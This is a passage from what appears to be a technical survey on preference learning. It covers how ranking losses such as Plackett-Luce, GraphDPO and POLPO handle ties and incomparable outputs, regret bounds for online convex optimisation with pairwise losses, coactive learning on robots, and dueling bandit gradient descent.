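LiRE also replaces the Bradley-Terry preference model with a linear one. The probability that segment A is preferred to segment B is A's predicted total reward divided by the sum of both totals, with no exponentials. The linear model spreads out the predicted rewards of the best segments.

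The main test used eight MetaWorld tasks and 500 judgments from a program that could see the true reward. Averaged over the tasks, the success rates were:

| Score function | Training epochs | Independent pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 300 | 40.4% | 45.9% |
| Linear | 300 | 53.7% | 74.8% |
| Exponential | 5,000 | 56.7% | 74.6% |

With the standard 300 epochs of training, ranked lists added 21 points with the linear score but only 5 with the usual exponential one, so much of LiRE's lead over earlier methods depends on the score function. With longer training, however, the lists added 18 points even with the exponential score, so the extra pairs help without the linear score too.

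One of the researchers also gave 200 judgments for each method on a button-pressing task. With the linear score, LiRE succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 43% for independent pairs, though this result comes from one rater and one task. Each question in LiRE depends on the previous answer, so several raters cannot work on the same list at once.

### The Plackett-Luce loss

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best output, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each choice has a probability proportional to the exponential of the output's reward. For three outputs,

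P(A ≻ B ≻ C) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))) × exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)))

With the rewards of 1, 1/3 and 0 from the running example, this is 0.532 × 0.583 = 0.310, compared with 1/6 for a random ranking.

Rafailov and colleagues turn the model into a training loss by replacing the rewards with DPO's scores. As with pairs, Z(x) cancels. If s_k is the score of the output ranked k-th, the loss is

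L = sum over k from 1 to K − 1 of [log(exp(s_k) + … + exp(s_K)) − s_k]

For two outputs this is the ordinary DPO loss. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the same loss but allows for errors in the recorded ranking.

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy with a loss of this form, called PRO. The loss scores each response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference policy, and includes an extra term that trains the model to imitate the top response. Song, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on dialogues and rated its responses with a separate reward model. With two responses per prompt, PRO was rated 55.4 and DPO 52.8. Adding a response from ChatGPT to each ranking raised these ratings to 68.0 and 64.1, but adding one from the weaker model Alpaca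 raised them only to 58.7 and 59.3. The quality of the added response affected these ratings more than the choice between PRO and DPO.

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compared ranking losses on the same lists of eight responses, labelled by an 11-billion-parameter preference model. With PaLM 2 as the judge, policies trained with the listwise Plackett-Luce loss and with the logistic loss on all pairs each won 67.1% of comparisons with reference summaries. On dialogue, the Plackett-Luce policy won 43.3% and the pairwise policy 44.8%. A listwise loss does not seem to add anything once the policy trains on every pair in the list.

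Their own method, LiPO-λ, did slightly better, with 68.3% and 47.9%. It keeps the pairwise logistic loss but weights each pair by two factors, the gap between the labels and the distance between the two responses' positions in the policy's current ranking. The Plackett-Luce loss treats three responses with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as three with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, whereas LiPO-λ's label factor for the top two responses is 58 times as large in the first list. Pairs with exactly equal labels drop out of the sum. Human raters chose LiPO-λ's summaries as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for pairwise DPO and 16% for the listwise version.

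### What a strict list does to ties

The Plackett-Luce loss needs a complete order, so tied outputs must be listed in an arbitrary order. Suppose A and B are both correct answers to a maths problem and C is wrong. If the list is A ≻ B ≻ C, the loss trains the policy to prefer A to B as well as to C, and the margin of A over B grows without limit as training on this list continues.

With more ties, the loss can even push a correct answer's score down. For three correct answers followed by a wrong one, all with equal scores, the pushes on the four scores are 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. The third answer is as good as the first two, but it loses two invented comparisons and wins only one real one.

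PRO can optionally divide the scores in each comparison by a temperature that rises as the reward gap shrinks, so that two responses with nearly equal rewards have little effect on each other. This requires a reward model to supply the gaps.

### GraphDPO

In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoid ordering tied outputs arbitrarily by not comparing them with each other. Their method, GraphDPO, represents the judgments as a directed graph in which each output is a node and each edge points from a better output to a worse one.

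For each prompt, the current policy generates K responses and a test scores them. Responses with the same score form an equivalence class. The preference graph has an edge from each response to every response in a lower-scoring class, and no edges within a class. In one example from a programming benchmark, two of eight programs pass 100% of the tests, three pass 60% and three pass 0%. These three classes give 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 21 edges, and the other seven pairs are ties.

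The loss then asks each response to win a choice against everything below it. With s_i as the DPO score of response i, its term is

ℓ_i = −s_i + log(exp(s_i) + sum of exp(s_j) over all responses j below i)

GraphDPO averages these terms over the responses that are preferred to at least one other. With one winner and one loser, the only term is −log σ(s_1 − s_2), which is DPO's loss. With a strict ranking of K responses, the loss is the Plackett-Luce loss divided by K − 1. In general, however, the choices overlap and the product of their probabilities is not the probability of any ranking, so Liu, Sun and colleagues call the loss a surrogate.

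In the case of two correct answers and a wrong one, A competes only with C, and so does B. If all three scores are equal, the pushes are as follows, with each loss averaged over its two terms:

| Output | Strict list A ≻ B ≻ C | GraphDPO |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| B (correct) | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| C (wrong) | −0.417 | −0.500 |

The strict list pushes A up four times as hard as B, while GraphDPO treats them equally.

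With a single wrong answer, GraphDPO is the same as DPO on the pairs (A, C) and (B, C). The two methods differ when several responses are ranked below another. For example, if a correct answer has a margin of −2 over one wrong answer and 3 over two others, pairwise DPO gives the three pairs weights of 0.881, 0.047 and 0.047. GraphDPO gives them weights of 0.870, 0.006 and 0.006. Because it compares the correct answer with all three wrong answers at once, it puts almost all the weight on the wrong answer that is still ahead of the correct one.

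*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses the same construction to rank language models: each model that solved a question competes against all those that failed it. It also describes the Davidson-Luce model, which extends Davidson's treatment of ties to larger sets and assigns a probability to a group of winners tying.

GraphDPO's loss can be computed in time that grows linearly with K, because all the responses in a class have the same responses below them. An implementation can add up exp(s_j) for each class, accumulate these sums from the bottom class upwards, and reuse them. In the example with eight programs, if all scores are 0, the class sums from top to bottom are 2, 3 and 3. Each top program then has a loss of log(1 + 6) = 1.95, and each middle one log(1 + 3) = 1.39. The saving matters little in practice because running the language model takes far longer than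 computing the loss. Liu, Sun and colleagues used the slower quadratic version in their experiments.

### Results on mathematics and programming

Liu, Sun and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with eight responses per problem. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH-500 contains competition problems, and APPS contains programming tasks. SWEPO is another extension of DPO, which compares weighted groups of responses. The accuracies in percent were:

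| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 80.9 | 32.8 | 44.2 |
| GRPO | 85.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| DPO, best and worst response | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| SWEPO | 91.3 | 85.0 | 67.4 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |
| GraphDPO with reference solutions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 73.8 |

The method in the last row adds a verified solution to each problem's graph, with extra weight early in training. This helps most when each problem has few responses. On GSM8K, it added 3 points with two responses per problem but only 0.3 with eight.

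An answer in GSM8K or MATH-500 is either right or wrong, so the graph has at most two classes. Liu, Sun and colleagues therefore point out that the gains on these tasks cannot come from the depth of the graph. They attribute the gains to comparing each correct answer with all the wrong ones at once and to not imposing a preference between tied answers.

Another of their experiments helps separate these two explanations. They trained PRO and GraphDPO with the same code and two, four or eight responses per problem. With two responses, both losses reduce to DPO whenever one answer is right and the other wrong. They differ only on ties, which PRO puts in an arbitrary order and GraphDPO skips. GraphDPO still scored 88.8% on GSM8K, compared with 86.7% for PRO, which suggests that the invented preferences alone lower PRO's score by about 2 points. The gap grew to 3.7 points with four or eight responses.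 Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

APPS is the only one of the three tasks where depth could matter, because its classes depend on the fraction of tests passed. But the untrained model's eight responses formed three or more classes on only 17.8% of 400 problems. On 53%, they formed a single class, which gives GraphDPO nothing to learn from.

GraphDPO improved on the untrained model by 16.8 points on problems with at most two classes, 25.9 with three and 36.2 with four or more. Liu, Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that depth helps. But the last group contains just 13 problems, and a model that gets several different partial scores on a problem may have more to gain from any kind of training. Breaking down PRO's improvement the same way would have been a better test.

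### Ties that are not transitive

Ties in pass rate are transitive, since two programs with the same rate as a third have the same rate as each other. Ties in human preferences often aren't. For example, someone may have no preference between two cups of coffee that differ by a grain of sugar, but prefer one when many such small differences add up.

*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) proposes a theory of such ties based on a just noticeable difference in value. In its simplest form, a semiorder ranks A above B if A's value exceeds B's by more than a fixed threshold, and ties them if their values differ by no more than the threshold. The Rao-Kupper model adds random noise to this rule.

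LiRE's own experiments contain ties of this kind. The program that stood in for a rater called two segments equal when their total rewards differed by less than 12.5. For segments worth 120, 110 and 100, it ties the first with the second and the second with the third, but prefers the first to the third. The list that LiRE builds then depends on which segment comes first:

- If 110 comes first, both of the others tie with it and join its group. LiRE then trains on a tie between 120 and 100, which the program would not have reported.
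- If 100 comes first, 110 joins it. If the program then compares 120 with 100, it places 120 in a higher group. LiRE infers that 120 beats 110, although the program would have called them equal.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that transitivity can fail in practice. LiRE did well despite such failures, but its advantage shrank as the threshold rose. At a threshold of 25, it did no better than independent pairs on the button-pressing task.

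A graph can represent these judgments without forcing them into classes. Strict preferences in a semiorder are still transitive, so the graph has no cycles. Here it would have one edge, from 120 to 100, and leave 110 unconnected. GraphDPO's loss works on any graph without cycles, but the computation can grow with the square of K. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested it only with classes.

### Incomparable outputs

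Two outputs can also lack a winner because each is better in a different way. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, give an example with three programs and three tests:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | fail |
| 2 | fail | fail | pass |
| 3 | pass | fail | fail |

Program 1 is better than program 3, since it passes the test that program 3 passes and one more. Program 2 is incomparable with both, because it passes a test that they fail and fails one that they pass. If "incomparable" meant "equal", programs 1 and 3 would both equal program 2 and therefore each other, which would remove the only preference among the three programs.

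GraphDPO puts incomparable programs in the same class if they have the same pass rate. But on APPS it would still rank program 1 above program 2, even though they are incomparable, because program 1 passes two tests and program 2 passes one. Ranking by pass rate ignores which tests each program passes.

Yamashita and colleagues' method, POLPO, uses only comparisons in which one output passes everything the other passes and more. It adds up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all the complete rankings that fit these comparisons, and trains the policy to raise the total. In the example, program 2 can be ranked anywhere, so three of the six rankings fit. Their total probability is σ(s_1 − s_3), so the loss is DPO's loss on programs 1 and 3, and program 2's score has no effect.

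To test whether leaving incomparable programs unranked helps, they ran the same loss with pass-rate classes instead. On short Python problems, with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 44.7% of solutions passed every test for POLPO and 42.0% for the pass-rate version. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67.9% and 67.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

They also provide an outside test of GraphDPO's loss, using their own graph of comparisons instead of pass-rate classes. The table shows the percentage of responses that met every requirement on the introductory APPS problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and on IFM5, a set of prompts with one to five checkable instructions, with a 4-billion-parameter model:

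| Method | APPS Introductory | IFM5 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward for passing everything | 23.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, reward for the pass rate | 23.3 | 57.1 |
| DPO on every comparison | 21.7 | 61.0 |
| GraphDPO | 21.8 | 59.6 |
| POLPO | 25.9 | 61.3 |

GraphDPO beat GRPO on instructions but not on programs, and did no better overall than DPO on the same comparisons. The APPS results come from one run each, but they still make it doubtful that GraphDPO's grouping of comparisons is better in general than treating them as separate pairs.

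### No gradient or a pull to zero

GraphDPO masks tied pairs, so they contribute no loss. LiRE instead gives each tied pair a label of 0.5, which pulls the margin between the two outputs toward zero.

Suppose that A and B are correct, C is wrong, and the policy scores A at 3 and the other two at 0. Before averaging, GraphDPO's terms push A up by 0.05 and B up by 0.5. B catches up somewhat, but only because it is still level with C. Once B is well ahead of C, its push fades too, and any remaining gap between A and B can persist. A half-label on A and B adds a pull of 0.45 toward closing their margin of 3, and this pull continues until their scores are equal.

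Pulling the two scores together is right when the tie means the two outputs have equal rewards, since the optimal policy then gives them equal scores. Masking tied pairs would let the policy drift towards one output, for example because it is longer, and would discard the ties that could correct a reliance on length.

If the tie only means that the test cannot distinguish the outputs, masking the pair is safer. Two programs that fail every test have the same pass rate, even if one is a single character away from working and the other is empty. Pulling their margin to zero would train the policy to treat them as equally good. Masking is also safer for incomparable outputs, which have not been judged equal.

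Ties caused by a perceptual threshold fall in between, because they show that a difference is small but not that it is zero. With the segments worth 120, 110 and 100, masking the ties leaves the middle segment's score undetermined and lets the margin between the other two grow without limit. Using half-labels on the two ties and the logistic loss on the one preference gives margins of 0.76 between neighbours and 1.51 between the extremes. The half-labels pull the margins toward zero, which conflicts with the preference, but the resulting scores still put all three segments in the right order.

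The experiments on LiRE and GraphDPO don't compare masking with half-labels. GraphDPO outperforms PRO, which is evidence against putting ties in an arbitrary order, but half-labels also avoid arbitrary ordering.

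## Online convex optimisation with pairwise losses

Judgments sometimes arrive one at a time, as when the owner of a household robot corrects it day by day. Online convex optimisation studies learners that must act between judgments, and it bounds their total loss for any sequence of judgments. Zinkevich (2003) introduced the setting in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*. One intended use was planning factory or farm production, where the value of the goods is unknown until they have been produced.

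### The protocol and online regret

The learner has a fixed set of allowed parameters. The set must be convex, which means that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, as a ball does. Each round t has four steps:

1. The learner chooses parameters w_t from the set.
2. A judgment on a pair of outputs arrives.
3. The learner suffers a loss ℓ_t(w_t), where ℓ_t is a convex function of the parameters. Along any straight line, its slope never decreases.
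4. The learner updates its parameters.

Online regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed parameters in hindsight:

R_T = sum of ℓ_t(w_t) − min over w of the sum of ℓ_t(w)

For example, if the learner's losses over 10,000 rounds total 5,900 and the best fixed parameters would have given a total of 5,750, the online regret is 150. This differs from the regret used to score trajectory segments.

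Kakade's lecture notes, *Online Convex Programming and Gradient Descent*, stress that the setting makes no statistical assumptions about the losses. The judge may therefore get tired, change taste or even try to mislead the learner.

Choosing the parameters that best fit the past judgments can fail badly. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives an example that carries over to comparisons. Suppose the only parameter is the margin of A over B, which must lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is minus the winner's margin. The judge first casts half a vote for B, then alternates between full votes for A and for B. After each vote, the best-fitting margin is either −1 or 1 and favours the option that loses the next vote, so the learner has a loss of 1 in every round after the first, while a constant margin of 0 would have had no loss.

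### Online gradient descent

Taking small steps avoids this problem. Let g_t be the gradient of ℓ_t at w_t. Online gradient descent takes a step of size η against the gradient. If the step leads outside the allowed set, the learner then projects back to the nearest point of the set:

w_{t+1} = the allowed point nearest to w_t − η · g_t

Suppose that no two allowed points are more than D apart and no gradient is longer than G. Kakade's proof tracks the distance from w_t to the best fixed parameters, w*. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the regret of one round satisfies

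ℓ_t(w_t) − ℓ_t(w*) ≤ g_t · (w_t − w*)

Expanding the squared distance after the step gives

‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η · g_t · (w_t − w*) + η²G²

The projection preserves this inequality, because moving to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it. Combining the two inequalities gives

ℓ_t(w_t) − ℓ_t(w*) ≤ (‖w_t − w*‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − w*‖²) / (2η) + ηG²/2

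Adding up the rounds cancels every distance except the first and the last, and the first is at most D. Therefore

R_T ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

The choice η = D/(G√T) makes both terms equal to DG√T/2, so

R_T ≤ DG√T

The proof works because a round with large regret moves the parameters closer to w*, and their starting distance from w* is limited.

With D = 2, G = 1 and T = 10,000, the total regret is at most 200, or 0.02 a round. For comparison, a policy that scores all outputs equally has a logistic loss of 0.693 a round. The average regret shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

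This step size requires knowing T in advance. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* instead uses steps of D/(G√t), which shrink each round. The bound is then 1.5 times as large, or 300 in the example.

No algorithm can improve on the order of DG√T in general, even when the losses come from a fixed distribution. Suppose the judge in the example with one margin decides every round by tossing a fair coin. Every strategy then has an expected total loss of zero. But after 10,000 tosses one side leads by about 80 on average, so the best fixed margin in hindsight has an average total loss of about −80. The expected regret is about 80, which is within a factor of three of the upper bound.

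Losses with more curvature allow regret that grows only with log T. The online Newton step, a method that also uses the curvature of past losses, achieves this for the logistic loss when the margins are limited. But the bound in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* also grows with the number of parameters. For ten parameters and margins between −1 and 1, it is about 2,200 after 10,000 rounds, and it is smaller than 2√T only after about three million rounds.

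### Which pairwise losses fit

Suppose that an output's score is a weighted sum of its features:

s(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing output y in situation x, such as the length of a summary or the height at which a robot carries a cup. The margin is then

d = w · (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B))

The margin is linear in the weights w, and a convex function of a linear function is convex, so any loss that is convex in the margin is also convex in w.

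The hinge and squared losses are convex in the margin. Most of the others follow from a single fact, that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex. Along any line, its second derivative is a variance, which cannot be negative. The logistic loss has this form, and the tie losses can be written using it. Chen and colleagues give the probabilities behind the Rao-Kupper and Davidson losses below, which leave out constants:

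| Judgment | Loss | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|
| Win, logistic | log(1 + exp(−d)) | 1 |
| Win, hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | 1 |
| Win, squared | (d − 1)² | 4, for margins from −1 to 1 |
| Tie, half-label | ½ log(1 + exp(−d)) + ½ log(1 + exp(d)) | 0.5 |
| Tie, Rao-Kupper | log(1 + exp(t − d)) + log(1 + exp(t + d)) | 1 |
| Tie, Davidson | log(exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν) | 0.5 |

GraphDPO's loss for equivalence classes is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of scores, minus a single score, so it is convex too. The norm of its gradient is at most the largest distance between the feature vectors of two outputs.

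The bound DG√T therefore still holds when a stream mixes wins, ties and ranked classes. If the weights and feature differences have length at most 1, then D = 2, and G = 1 for every loss in the table except the squared loss, which has G = 4. For T = 10,000, this raises the bound from 200 to 800.

Learning the tie parameter along with the weights also keeps the problem convex. The Rao-Kupper losses for wins and ties are jointly convex in w and the threshold t, and the Davidson losses are in w and log ν. The threshold must stay above a positive minimum because the slope of the Rao-Kupper tie loss in t is unbounded near zero.

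With D = 2 in this example, no margin exceeds 1, so the model never assigns a preference a probability above 73%. An allowed set ten times as wide permits margins up to 10 but raises the bound to 2,000.

The symmetric losses that resist randomly flipped labels don't fit this framework. If f(d) + f(−d) is constant and f is convex, then f must also be concave, so it is a straight line. The sigmoid and ramp losses are symmetric but not straight lines, so they are not convex. If one of them is chosen for its robustness, the regret bound no longer applies.

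### Log-linear policies

In DPO, the scores come from the policy's probabilities, which are not linear in its parameters. The margin can still be linear. A log-linear policy gives each output a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features:

π(y|x) = exp(θ · φ(x, y)) / (sum of exp(θ · φ(x, y′)) over all outputs y′)

The policy with one adjustable number for each of A, B and C is an example. The denominator is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it cancels in the difference of their log-probabilities. If the reference policy is log-linear with parameters θ_ref, DPO's margin is

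d = β · (θ − θ_ref) · (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B))

DPO's loss is therefore convex in θ. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) shows that DPO then amounts to logistic regression on feature differences, with true parameters β(θ* − θ_ref), where θ* is the parameter of the optimal policy. A reference policy of another form only adds a constant to each margin, so the loss remains convex.

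The denominators cancel only when the policy makes a single choice among whole outputs. Contrastive preference learning adds up log-probabilities over the steps of a trajectory, and each state has its own denominator. Two segments that pass through different states leave different denominators in the margin, so the loss need not be convex. The same happens in a language model that chooses one token at a time, because once two responses differ, their later tokens follow different text. Even training only the model's last layer with DPO does not guarantee a convex loss, whereas training only the last layer of a reward model does if that layer computes a weighted sum of fixed features.

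One way to restore the cancellation for trajectories is to model how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) assumes these frequencies are log-linear, so the DPO loss again resembles logistic regression. But some policy must be able to produce the frequencies in that environment. This requirement is linear in the frequencies but not in the parameters, so the set of allowed parameters need not be convex.

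Neural networks do not generally give convex losses either. For example, a network's margin on a pair might be uv, the product of two weights. The margin is 1 at both u = v = 1 and u = v = −1, so the logistic loss is 0.313 at both points. At their midpoint, u = v = 0, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

The theory therefore applies most directly to linear reward models. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) trains one with a variant of online gradient descent that adjusts its steps to the curvature of past losses. The algorithm processes each comparison once, so it doesn't need to store the whole dataset or recompute the gradient over it in every round.

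### What low regret implies about the policy

Low online regret means that the learner predicts the judgments almost as well as the best fixed parameters would. Those parameters may still be poor, for example if the features leave out what the judges care about. A robot whose features do not include its distance to people cannot learn to keep a knife away from them, however low its regret.

If the judgments are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a standard argument shows that the average of the learner's parameters has an expected loss on new comparisons that exceeds that of the best fixed parameters by at most the average regret, R_T/T. Wang, Khardon and colleagues (2013) show in *Online Learning with Pairwise Loss Functions* that this argument fails when the learner pairs each new example with all the earlier ones, and prove a replacement bound for that case.

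Even a small excess loss gives only a weak guarantee of accuracy. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* defines a policy's accuracy as how often the preferred output's probability, relative to the other output's, is higher under the policy than under the reference policy. If the logistic loss exceeds the lowest possible value by ε, the accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the best possible. With ε = 0.02, this is 20 percentage points, so if the best possible accuracy is 73%, the guarantee is 53%, barely better than chance. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 2 points requires ε = 0.0002, which the regret bound ensures only after 100 million comparisons. These are worst-case figures, and real training can do much better.

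High accuracy doesn't guarantee good outputs either, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* points out. The preferred output can become more likely relative to the other while the probability of both falls. Low regret also gives no information about outputs that nobody has compared.

Other work bounds the regret of the policy itself, measured by the quality of its outputs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an algorithm that, in each round, draws two answers from its current policy, receives a preference between them and updates the policy. With linear function approximation, its total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T.

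*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves the stronger result that total regret stays below a fixed number however long training lasts. Its conditions include bounded rewards and imply that the regret in each round is either zero or at least some fixed positive amount. Under these conditions, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially after an initial period, so the expected regrets add up to a finite total. Choosing outputs well enough to get such guarantees is a separate problem from minimising the loss on comparisons chosen by someone else.

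### Coactive learning

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced coactive learning, in which the user gives feedback on the learner's own best guess. This connects the convex loss to the quality of the outputs. In each round, the learner proposes the output y with the highest score, and the user returns an output ȳ that is somewhat better but need not be the best. For example, a person might correct a few words of a machine translation without rewriting it.

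Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, starts with all weights at zero and adds the feature difference:

w_{t+1} = w_t + φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t)

If a robot carries a cup 30 centimetres above the table and the user lowers the path to 10 centimetres, the weight on height falls by 20. When the user accepts the proposal, the difference is zero, so the weights stay the same.

The bound depends on how much the user improves each proposal. Let U be the user's true score, which the learner never observes, and let y* be the best output. Feedback is α-informative, with α between 0 and 1, if

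U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α · (U(y*) − U(y)) − ξ

The shortfall ξ is zero when the user closes at least a fraction α of the gap in value between the proposal and the best output. If the proposal is worth 4, the best output is worth 10, and α = 0.5, the user should return an output worth at least 7. Returning one worth 6 gives a shortfall of 1. The algorithm does not require α or ξ as inputs, and a version of the bound holds even if users meet this condition only on average.

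Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that U is linear, U = w* · φ, and that no feature vector is longer than R. They prove that the average regret, now measured by the true score, satisfies

(1/T) · sum of (U(y*_t) − U(y_t)) ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) · sum of ξ_t

The bound can be derived from online gradient descent with the linear loss −d, where d is the margin of the user's output over the learner's:

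- The learner proposed its highest-scoring output, so d is at most zero under its current weights and its loss is never negative.
- Under the true weights w*, d is the user's improvement, so the loss of w* is minus that improvement. The online regret is therefore at least the total improvement.
- The gradients are at most 2R long, and the weights start at a distance of ‖w*‖ from w*. The earlier proof then limits the total improvement to 2R‖w*‖√T. The step size doesn't matter here, because rescaling the weights leaves the ranking unchanged.
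- Each improvement is at least α times that round's regret minus the shortfall. Dividing the total by αT gives the bound.

This argument depends on the choice of proposal. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) first applies a general bound for convex surrogate losses to coactive learning, but the resulting total regret can grow in proportion to T, which is no guarantee. It recovers the √T rate only by using the linear form of the policy and following the original proof.

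The 1/√T rate is also the best possible in general. In Shivaswamy and Joachims' worst case, every round involves a new feature, so nothing from earlier rounds helps the learner with its next proposal. In real tasks, rounds share features, so learning can be much faster.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether ordinary behaviour gives informative feedback by studying 16 students who answered questions with Google. They built a new ranking by moving the results a student clicked to the top. Human assessors judged the new ranking better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, and most of the remaining rankings had not changed. The feedback stayed accurate when the researchers reversed the results or swapped the top two.

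On a web-search dataset with noisy feedback, the perceptron's regret settled above zero, as the shortfall term predicts. The perceptron still did better over most of the run than a ranking method retrained whenever the data grew by 10%, and it took about 30 minutes instead of 20 hours.

### Teaching trajectories to two robots

Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, applied coactive learning to two robots with two arms each, PR2 and Baxter. They call their version the trajectory preference perceptron (TPP). For each task, a planner samples possible trajectories and TPP proposes the one with the highest score. The user can then improve the proposal in three ways:

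- Re-ranking: the user watches the trajectories in order of score and clicks on the first one that is better than the top one.
- Moving the arm: Baxter's arms become weightless when someone holds the wrist, so the user can push one point of the path to a better position.
- Editing on a screen: for PR2, which lacks this mode, the user drags a point of the path in a simulator.

These corrections are easier than demonstrating an ideal trajectory, which would require the user to control seven joints of an arm throughout the movement.

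The score is linear in the features. Some features describe how the carried object passes near or over other objects, depending on whether each object is heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic. Another 75 describe the arm's position, the carried object's tilt and shaking, and its distance from nearby surfaces. With these features, TPP can learn to keep water away from a laptop or to carry eggs low over the table.

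The regret bound carries over if the user's true score is linear in these features, but part of its proof assumes that the robot scores its own proposal at least as high as the user's correction. This holds for re-ranking, where both trajectories come from the same sample. It may fail when the user reshapes a path by hand, because the new path may not be in the sample and could already score higher than the proposal.

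Jain and colleagues tested TPP on 35 household tasks with PR2 and 16 grocery-checkout tasks with Baxter. Experts rated 2,100 household and 1,300 checkout trajectories from 1 to 5, and the algorithms had no access to these ratings. The table shows the rating of each method's top-ranked trajectory divided by the rating of the best one available, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback. The tasks near people involved moving objects such as knives or hot drinks.

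| Method | Checkout, all | Checkout, near people | Household, all | Household, near people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path planner without preferences | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Hand-coded preferences | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| MMP-online | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| TPP | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

MMP-online learns from the same kind of feedback but treats every correction as the best possible trajectory. A later correction may improve on an earlier one, so the corrections contradict one another as they accumulate. The result supports treating a correction only as evidence that one trajectory is better than another.

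TPP also learned much faster than the theory guarantees. If feature vectors and true weights have length at most 1, and α is 0.5, the largest possible regret is 2 and the bound on average regret after 20 rounds is 0.89. The features probably explain much of the difference. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) also ran TPP with one group of features at a time in an earlier version of the checkout experiment, reported in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*. The weakest group scored 0.75, well above the hand-coded preferences, and the features describing the object's own movement scored 0.86 alone.

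Training on similar tasks gave TPP a better start on new ones, although an untrained version eventually caught up. After about five rounds of feedback, TPP overtook a method trained directly on the experts' ratings. That method could not learn from feedback on the new task, so this result shows the benefit of adapting to a task more than the benefit of using comparisons instead of ratings.

Five people who had not worked on the project then each trained Baxter on ten checkout tasks, stopping when they were satisfied. They needed about three re-rankings and two arm corrections per task, which took 5.5 minutes on average. They relied more on moving the arm for harder tasks. Two others trained PR2.

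The Baxter users rated their own final trajectories 3.8 out of 5 on average, and those trained by the other users about 3.6. Jain and colleagues conclude that preferences varied slightly between users, because each user's two averages differed by a mean of 0.6. But two of the five users rated the others' trajectories higher than their own, so the study gives little evidence that a robot needs to learn each person's preferences separately.

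## Learning when only the winner is observed

Online gradient descent needs the gradient of each round's loss. In the previous section, the learner could always compute it because the loss was a known function of the judgment and the parameters. But sometimes the true loss is hidden, and the learner sees only which of two parameter settings did better. For example, a company can change the weights in its search engine and find out which of two versions users prefer, but no user reports a number for how good each version is. Researchers call this problem a continuous dueling bandit, where "bandit" means that the learner gets feedback only on the options it tries.

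### Dueling bandit gradient descent

Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, proposed an algorithm for search engines. An engine can mix the results of two ranking functions into one list and use the clicks to decide which function did better. Each round of their algorithm, dueling bandit gradient descent, has three steps:

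1. Draw a random direction u of length 1.
2. Compare the current parameters w with w + δu, where δ is a small positive number.
3. If the new parameters win, move w by ηu. If they lose, leave w where it is.

As in online gradient descent, the algorithm projects any point outside the allowed set back into it.

A single comparison is a weak guide, but uphill moves win slightly more often than downhill ones. Let U be the hidden utility and σ the link function. For small δ,

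P(w + δu wins) = σ(U(w + δu) − U(w)) ≈ ½ + σ′(0) · δ · (∇U · u)

The ½ has no effect on the average step, because u and −u are equally likely. With n parameters, the average of (∇U · u)u over all directions is ∇U/n, so

average step ≈ η · δ · σ′(0) · ∇U / n

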